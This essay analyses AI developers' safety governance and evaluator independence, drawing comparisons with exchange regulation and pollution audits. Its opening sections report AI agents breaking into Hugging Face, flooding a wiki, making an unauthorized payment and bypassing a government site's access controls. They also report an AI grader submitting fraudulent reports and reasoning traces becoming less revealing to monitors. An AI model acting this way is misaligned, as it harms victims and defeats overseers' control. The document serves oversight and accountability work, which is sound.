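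None of this is clear evidence of a commercial motive. Stopping the test in June would have delayed some of OpenAI's research but would not have reduced its sales. Its choice of what to monitor may have mattered more. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. After the attack, the company did accept substantial setbacks to its own work. It delayed training its most advanced models, and on July 25 it stopped all work with the model mainly responsible.

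OpenAI also invited METR, the nonprofit that had examined Anthropic's research, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

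METR investigated the agents over a period OpenAI chose, June 26 to July 13. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, as well as the earlier incidents in training, so METR did not examine why staff had failed to act on the signs in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It admitted that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future.

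### Late discovery and late disclosure

OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose every incident. In early September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. OpenAI promised to write one, but Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers were skeptical of a voluntary framework.

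OpenAI soon disclosed more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. By mid-October, its public list had 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent made an unauthorized payment on June 26, and OpenAI found out in September.

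In another case from June, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI marked the incident as critical but did not add it to the public list until October. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not name the website.

When a developer takes several months to tell a victim what its agents did, it may have discovered the incident late because its monitoring is poor, or it may have known earlier and withheld the information. Late discovery is likely to be common, because reviewing the activity of millions of agents is expensive and can only turn up bad news. Reporting deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident, like California's, put no pressure on it to look sooner.

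The EU's rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies only after a model is on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage.

Detection may also become harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra found that the reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehavior than an earlier model's had, according to Fortune. The software that grades agents' work is also unreliable. Forlini reports that the grader in the hospital data case did not consistently mark the agent's behavior as a problem, and that in October another grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

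### Nineteen incidents or more than eighty

State governments began asking OpenAI for a fuller account during the summer. Fifteen formed a coalition to demand transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California served its own on September 29 as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

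California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials told it of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, over four times the number on the public list a month earlier. The two figures may not be comparable, since one entry on the list could cover several events and OpenAI may have left out minor ones. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "just a smattering of publicly available information".

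OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, the organizations it had notified and its new disclosure framework. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major developer has encountered. Press coverage partly supports this. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies.

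The financial penalty would probably matter less than the publicity or a court order. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants restitution and an order to change OpenAI's practices. If OpenAI loses mainly because of incidents it disclosed, other developers will have a reason to disclose fewer, but if it loses because it withheld information from the state, they will have a reason to keep better records and hand them over.

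## Can separation inside the company protect evaluators and enforcers?

A lawsuit like California's comes after the damage. Exchanges also have safeguards that should work earlier, by letting staff who find a problem act on it even when this costs the business money. Most of these safeguards separate those staff from the people who bring in revenue. AI developers have built some rough equivalents, but a model's evaluators are harder to separate from its builders than market surveillance is from sales.

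### What the CFTC would make binding

At many exchanges, a chief regulatory officer runs the policing. If this officer answers to the chief executive, the executive can cut the officer's pay or staff after an unwelcome case. The usual remedy is to have the officer supervised by a regulatory oversight committee of directors from outside the business, rather than by the chief executive.

CFTC guidance already recommends such committees, and most US derivatives exchanges have one. The rule the agency proposed in August 2026, the same one that covers affiliates, would make them compulsory. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures*, set out the terms:

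| Safeguard | Proposed term | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public directors | At least 35% of the board and of any executive committee | A board on which everyone gains from leniency |
| Regulatory oversight committee | Public directors only. It supervises the chief regulatory officer and reports yearly to the board and the CFTC | Managers starving or overruling the regulatory staff |
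| Disciplinary panels | At least one public director, except in routine matters | Industry insiders judging one another |
| Examiners of brokers' finances | Report to the board, or to a committee or officer responsible for compliance | Commercial managers leaning on examiners |
| Separation from affiliates | Procedures covering staff, systems and offices | An affiliate seeing confidential data or influencing surveillance |

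A public director has no material relationship to the exchange. The CFTC would require 35% of directors to be public, which means four on a ten-member board, and the other six could still outvote them. Before its 2003 reform, the New York Stock Exchange had a larger share, 12 public directors out of 27, and they did not stop the specialists' abuses.

The oversight committee is probably the stronger safeguard, because industry directors have no vote on it. It can also use its yearly report to tell the CFTC if managers are leaving the regulatory staff short of resources. The terms set no minimum budget, so the committee has to judge whether the program has enough. NYSE Regulation was better protected, because its parent could not take back unspent money.

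According to Davis Polk, an exchange with an affiliate would also have to document each conflict of interest that arises and how the exchange resolved it. An investigator could later read those records even if nobody objected at the time.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The closest equivalent to a regulatory oversight committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object to the change, but they set conditions.

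Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The CFTC's board terms contain nothing this strict.

Most decisions never need the committee to intervene. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

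The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is partial evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

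The boards of the foundation and the company overlap heavily. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a condition requiring at least two such directors within a year. OpenAI seems to have met it by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI was probably not looking for a docile overseer when it chose him.

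The committee's resources are a more serious weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum obliges the company to give the foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. So the committee could probably get staff if the board backed it, but most of the board's members also govern the company.

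Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director, much as listed companies decide which of their directors are independent.

The foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% share of the company is worth close to $200 billion. If halting a release lowered that value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion. By comparison, it said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Its directors are supposed to ignore such losses when they judge safety, but an outsider could not easily tell whether they had.

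### Anthropic's Trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect the other three. Existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one appointment.

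The Trust doesn't fully control its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, says that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one designated seat and put the decision to a staff vote. That seat matters because the founders already elect three directors and need only one more for a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

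Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and later stepped down to take a job at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient, and a waiting period of a year or two before taking a job there would reduce the temptation.

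It is unclear whether the Trust can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes it as able to stop company decisions. Stokel-Walker could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over a powerful but dangerous model, and quoted a law professor, Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. The trustees can replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

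In practice, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off. In 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder knows the models well and is hard to intimidate, but Kaplan also owns a lot of stock and helps elect three of the directors above him. By contrast, an exchange's chief regulatory officer would not normally be one of its controlling shareholders.

The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were two directors whom the Trust had appointed. One runs the drug company Novartis and the other is a former White House official. They could serve as an oversight committee if the officer had to answer to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's members in October were experts in global health, economics, national security and physics.

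### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on management, through two councils led by senior staff. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's principles, and the AGI Safety Council works on the dangers of very capable models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework names both among the bodies that may review the company's plans when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

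The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking their parent company, Google, for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, and that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

| | Who appoints | Who can overrule | Who controls pay and budget | Known blocks on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board could change its powers, after telling California | Company supplies resources. Foundation's board settles disputes | Two formal requests for delay |
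| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | Nominating committee and staff, on one board seat | Not clear from public documents | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Presumably the chief executive or board | Anthropic | None attributed to the officer |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Google's management | Google's management | None |

If a council has never blocked a release, it is hard to tell why. Managers may withdraw weak proposals before it meets, or the council may approve everything. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview without any known order from the Trust, so management can be cautious on its own.

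### What happens under pressure

The best-known test of a developer's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A later review found that the cause of the firing had been a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety.

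Many of those employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. They may also have admired him or thought the board had behaved badly. Still, the episode is a reason for caution about Anthropic's staff vote, since those voters own shares too.

Evaluators who own company shares have the same conflict. Suppose an evaluator owns $3 million of stock, and news of a delayed release would lower its price by 5%. Reporting a danger that delays the release would cost the evaluator $150,000. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but the loss from a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while the disaster may never happen.

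A developer could pay its evaluators in cash instead. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Fifty evaluators would then cost $50 million a year, about 0.04% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand. The company might have to pay more because some evaluators would dislike missing out on their colleagues' gains.

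Equity can also keep former staff quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Most people would probably have signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report, and he kept his shares.

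Safety teams have not lasted long at OpenAI either. In 2023 the company created a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up a team that advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led that team, said on leaving that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

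OpenAI said it was spreading the first team's work across its research groups, which could in principle bring safety researchers closer to the models. Departures are also a biased sample, because satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. But Leike made a specific complaint about the resource his team most needed. Anthropic has also lost people over safety. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he saw as irresponsible AI development.

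### Who may speak up

An employee who disagrees with a decision can do more good by reporting it than by resigning. California's SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports it receives.

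The protection doesn't cover leaks to the press and generally excludes staff whose work has nothing to do with risk. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 may have included some of these staff. The team might also have struggled to show that the messages pointed to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report something illegal.

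Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. Federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report securities fraud, which could protect an employee who believes Anthropic has misled shareholders about a model's dangers.

### Why evaluators need the builders

An exchange's surveillance staff study other firms' orders and trades. They can do most of this from the records, without help from the sales department, so the exchange loses fairly little by giving them separate offices and systems.

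Evaluators of AI models depend much more on the people they would be separated from. They need versions of the model without safeguards, as well as knowledge of how it was trained and which tools bring out its best performance. Suppose a developer sets its threshold for concern at finding 10 of 20 weaknesses in a test network. The model finds 12 with tools set up by the engineers who trained it, but only five when a separate team tests it using the manual. Because of its isolation, the team honestly reports that the model is below the threshold, which is the same error a biased team would have made.

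Builders also know things that no test would reveal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, on why outside assessors should interview a developer's employees: "They help you find your blind spots." The company's own evaluators have the same reason to talk to the builders. OpenAI's teams shared too little about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and separating them further could have made that worse.

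However, evaluators who work closely with builders may hesitate to ruin their launch, because they may need the builders' help again soon or hope to join their team one day.

A developer can reduce this problem by having builders and evaluators test the model together, then having someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch decide whether the evidence is good enough. That person would report to a committee of outside directors, as a chief regulatory officer does. Evaluators who disagreed could put their reasons in writing, and the committee would receive them unedited. This arrangement would have to leave out the CFTC's ban on sharing staff and offices, because the ban would weaken the tests.

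Protected budgets carry over well to AI companies, but evaluators need computing power and time at least as much as money. A committee could guarantee them, for example, 5% of the computing power used to train a model and 20 working days before release, and managers would need the committee's consent to reduce either. Leike's team was promised computing power, but nobody outside management could enforce the promise.

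Misuse enforcement is more like an exchange's surveillance, so stricter separation makes sense. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation doesn't need to know whether the customer pays $20 a month or $10 million a year, and the company can forbid its sales staff to contact the reviewer. Engineers would still have to build the classifiers, but the oversight committee could approve how sensitive they are. Everyone in the company would notice a ban on a very large customer, so a panel with an outside member could decide those cases, as at an exchange.

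A developer can undo these protections more easily than an exchange, which would need to keep its committee to comply with the CFTC's rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Not For Private Gain, the narrower framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 omits this role. OpenAI could therefore probably weaken the group without violating the narrower framework.

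Thomas proposes giving safety staff some standing that their employer can't take away. Anyone who signed off on an evaluation would need a license from an outside body and could raise concerns directly with its board. The license would make the signer personally accountable. It might also make it easier to refuse to sign off, because a safety officer fired for an honest judgment could take the license to another developer.

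## Can outside evaluators be independent if the developer chooses and pays them?

An AI developer's safety staff depend on the company for pay, computing power and promotion, however carefully it separates them from the sales department. Outside evaluators depend on the developer less, but they cannot examine an unreleased model unless it gives them access, and it also pays some of them.

### Who tests from outside

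Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to use outside tests. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommended such tests "where appropriate" to build confidence in safety claims.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people did this work full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much less.

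Both government institutes have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so a developer can't reward them with fees for a favorable report, but it can still decide whether they get access and for how long. Outside testers of all kinds rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. At best, they could read a model's written reasoning, test versions without safeguards and see some confidential documents. They almost never saw the model's internal workings.

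An executive order in June 2026 set up a federal process for testing models before release, but participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Under an earlier American arrangement, Scale AI agreed to run tests with CAISI's predecessor and said that developers could choose whether to share their results with the government.

| Tester | Who selects it | Who pays | Access | Control over publication |
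|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Mostly METR's donors | Close to an employee's, for six people | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Unsettled |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, if the developer agrees | UK government | Remote, usually for days or weeks | Institute publishes some methods and findings |
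| CAISI | US government, if the developer agrees | US government | Remote, usually for days or weeks | Few public reports |

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for testers than before. According to InternetUA, six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

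Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are an improvement on those for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for that report but kept approval over non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

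An evaluator's right to criticize redactions is valuable because a report can contain many of them, as METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating did. Readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn whether the evaluator thought the company had a good reason to hide it.

METR doesn't depend much on Anthropic's money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

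METR depends on developers for access, and it says this influenced some of the drafting of its report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could presumably also end the current arrangement, much as the New York Stock Exchange let its contract with FINRA expire and took back its market surveillance.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center alongside some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks, but a bank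 cannot remove its examiners.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many members think AI could be catastrophic. Shared beliefs of that kind could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient.

METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's conclusions and criticized the company's evidence, which gives some reassurance about its independence. But we don't know what criticisms, if any, it decided to leave out.

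### The evaluator that is also a customer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also embed evaluators in the company. The evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as intended, and test safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this work.

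Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture appears to fail this condition. It also helps other companies adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass its consultants. However, Accenture is large enough that, unlike a small evaluator, it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble.

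The signatories also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with the developer's board, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons. METR's terms at Anthropic meet some of these conditions, but Anthropic has not publicly guaranteed that METR would keep its access after an unflattering report.

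### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the state regulator.

The system had strict rules on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

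In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Plant | Lottery |
| Who paid | Plant | Central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
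| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives affected their reporting.

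Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks as one package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They added the reward for accuracy a year later and found signs that it helped further, but they did not test it separately by random assignment.

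They also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can win work by being known as lenient, and re-checks do little to prevent this. If a lottery assigns auditors but nobody re-checks their readings, a plant can pay an auditor on the side. Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented widespread false reporting, which suggests that rotation alone is not enough.

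Credit ratings provide similar evidence, though not from an experiment. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is consistent with fees influencing ratings, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be unusual in other ways.

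### Rules for AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed rules for AI auditors, mostly adapted from accounting. An auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, possibly in a public register, and keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor risked losing consulting income as well as audit fees if it upset Enron.

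People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper doesn't set the length of this period, because a long one might exclude too many of the few qualified people. Alternatively, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, without leading the audit.

The rules on equity are a similar compromise. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer, though other team members could if they disclosed them. Many AI experts own such shares, and excluding all of these experts might leave too few auditors. But a specialist with a large holding could then do much of the technical work while someone else led the audit in name only. Brundage and colleagues recognize that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Anthropic has stated a stricter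 principle, that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

The hardest rule to meet limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

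Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and would gain business if audits became common. The paper's case for auditing therefore deserves some scrutiny, but most of the rules it proposes would make auditors' work harder.

Several evaluation organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has written a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard's main conditions. Evaluators need to be able to ask the model their own questions and, ideally, examine its internals. They need enough time and computing power to follow up on what they find, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. AEF-1 also forbids pay that depends on the findings, as do the paper's own rules.

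METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, have adopted the standard. SecureBio says that developers cannot redact its results to hide unfavorable findings, and that it will tell readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, and an evaluator can meet them all and still never be invited back. Adan and colleagues so also ask who controls the resources an evaluator needs to keep working. They treat a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By this measure, METR controls most of its money but not its access to models.

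### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028, so they will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators.

But audits in Gujarat were compulsory too, and they were unreliable while plants chose and paid their auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a developer might cite a clean audit in court as proof that it had been careful, even if it had picked the most lenient auditor.

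The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers may choose whether to sign it, but those that comply are presumed to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified ones. That exception could be important because the field is so small. Signatories must also provide "appropriate" access, which the code does not define precisely. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

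The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, and when it does, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers it runs on. Under the draft, evaluators could get as much access as the developer gives its own employees.

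### A lottery with two tickets

Gujarat's lottery worked with many interchangeable auditors. In the second year, 27 firms took part, so a plant's chance of drawing any particular one averaged about 4%. AI evaluators are more specialized. If only two organizations can properly test a model for biological dangers, a lottery would give each developer a 50% chance of getting the one it would have chosen.

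Even a lottery between two evaluators has some value, because neither can improve its chance of getting the work by being lenient. But the developer can still offer other rewards, such as consulting contracts, jobs or free computing power. An evaluator that expects to be assigned the same developer every other year also has more reason to stay on good terms with it than an auditor has with a factory they may never inspect again. A lottery among so few evaluators would therefore depend heavily on the bans on side business and the cooling-off periods.

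The shortage of evaluators also makes it tempting to accept some that have their own interests at stake. Besides Accenture, Anthropic has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Anthropic's.

Rotating evaluators is harder for AI than for factories. An auditor in Gujarat spent about a day on each visit, but METR's staff spent eleven weeks on one question about Anthropic. If a new team came every year, it would spend much of its time learning how the developer works. It would then take confidential knowledge of the developer's methods to a competitor, and the developer could reasonably object to that.

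Re-checks would probably transfer best to AI evaluation. The developer could keep a copy of each tested model, and a second team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests without the first team knowing which ones. This would be fairly cheap for automated tests. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

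Re-checks work less well for matters of judgment. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same technology, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so if one evaluator reported an acceleration of 2 and another found 1.4, the difference wouldn't show that either was biased. Paying evaluators to match the re-checks would then reward them for guessing the second team's result.

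### What a pooled fund would fix

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $10 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a favorable report, but only a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then reduces the evaluator's expected fees for the next year by $4 million. That loss disappears if a fund pays the evaluator and someone other than the developer assigns the work.

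Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for such a fund, which developers would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. The contributions need not burden developers. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million, about 70% of what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

Who runs the fund matters because evaluators chosen by the Forum, which belongs to the developers, would have to please the whole industry instead of a single company. Developers that wanted easy audits could agree to fund lenient evaluators for everyone, much as brokers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model benefit from a self-regulatory organization that rarely investigates. A public agency could assign the work instead, but it would need enough expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

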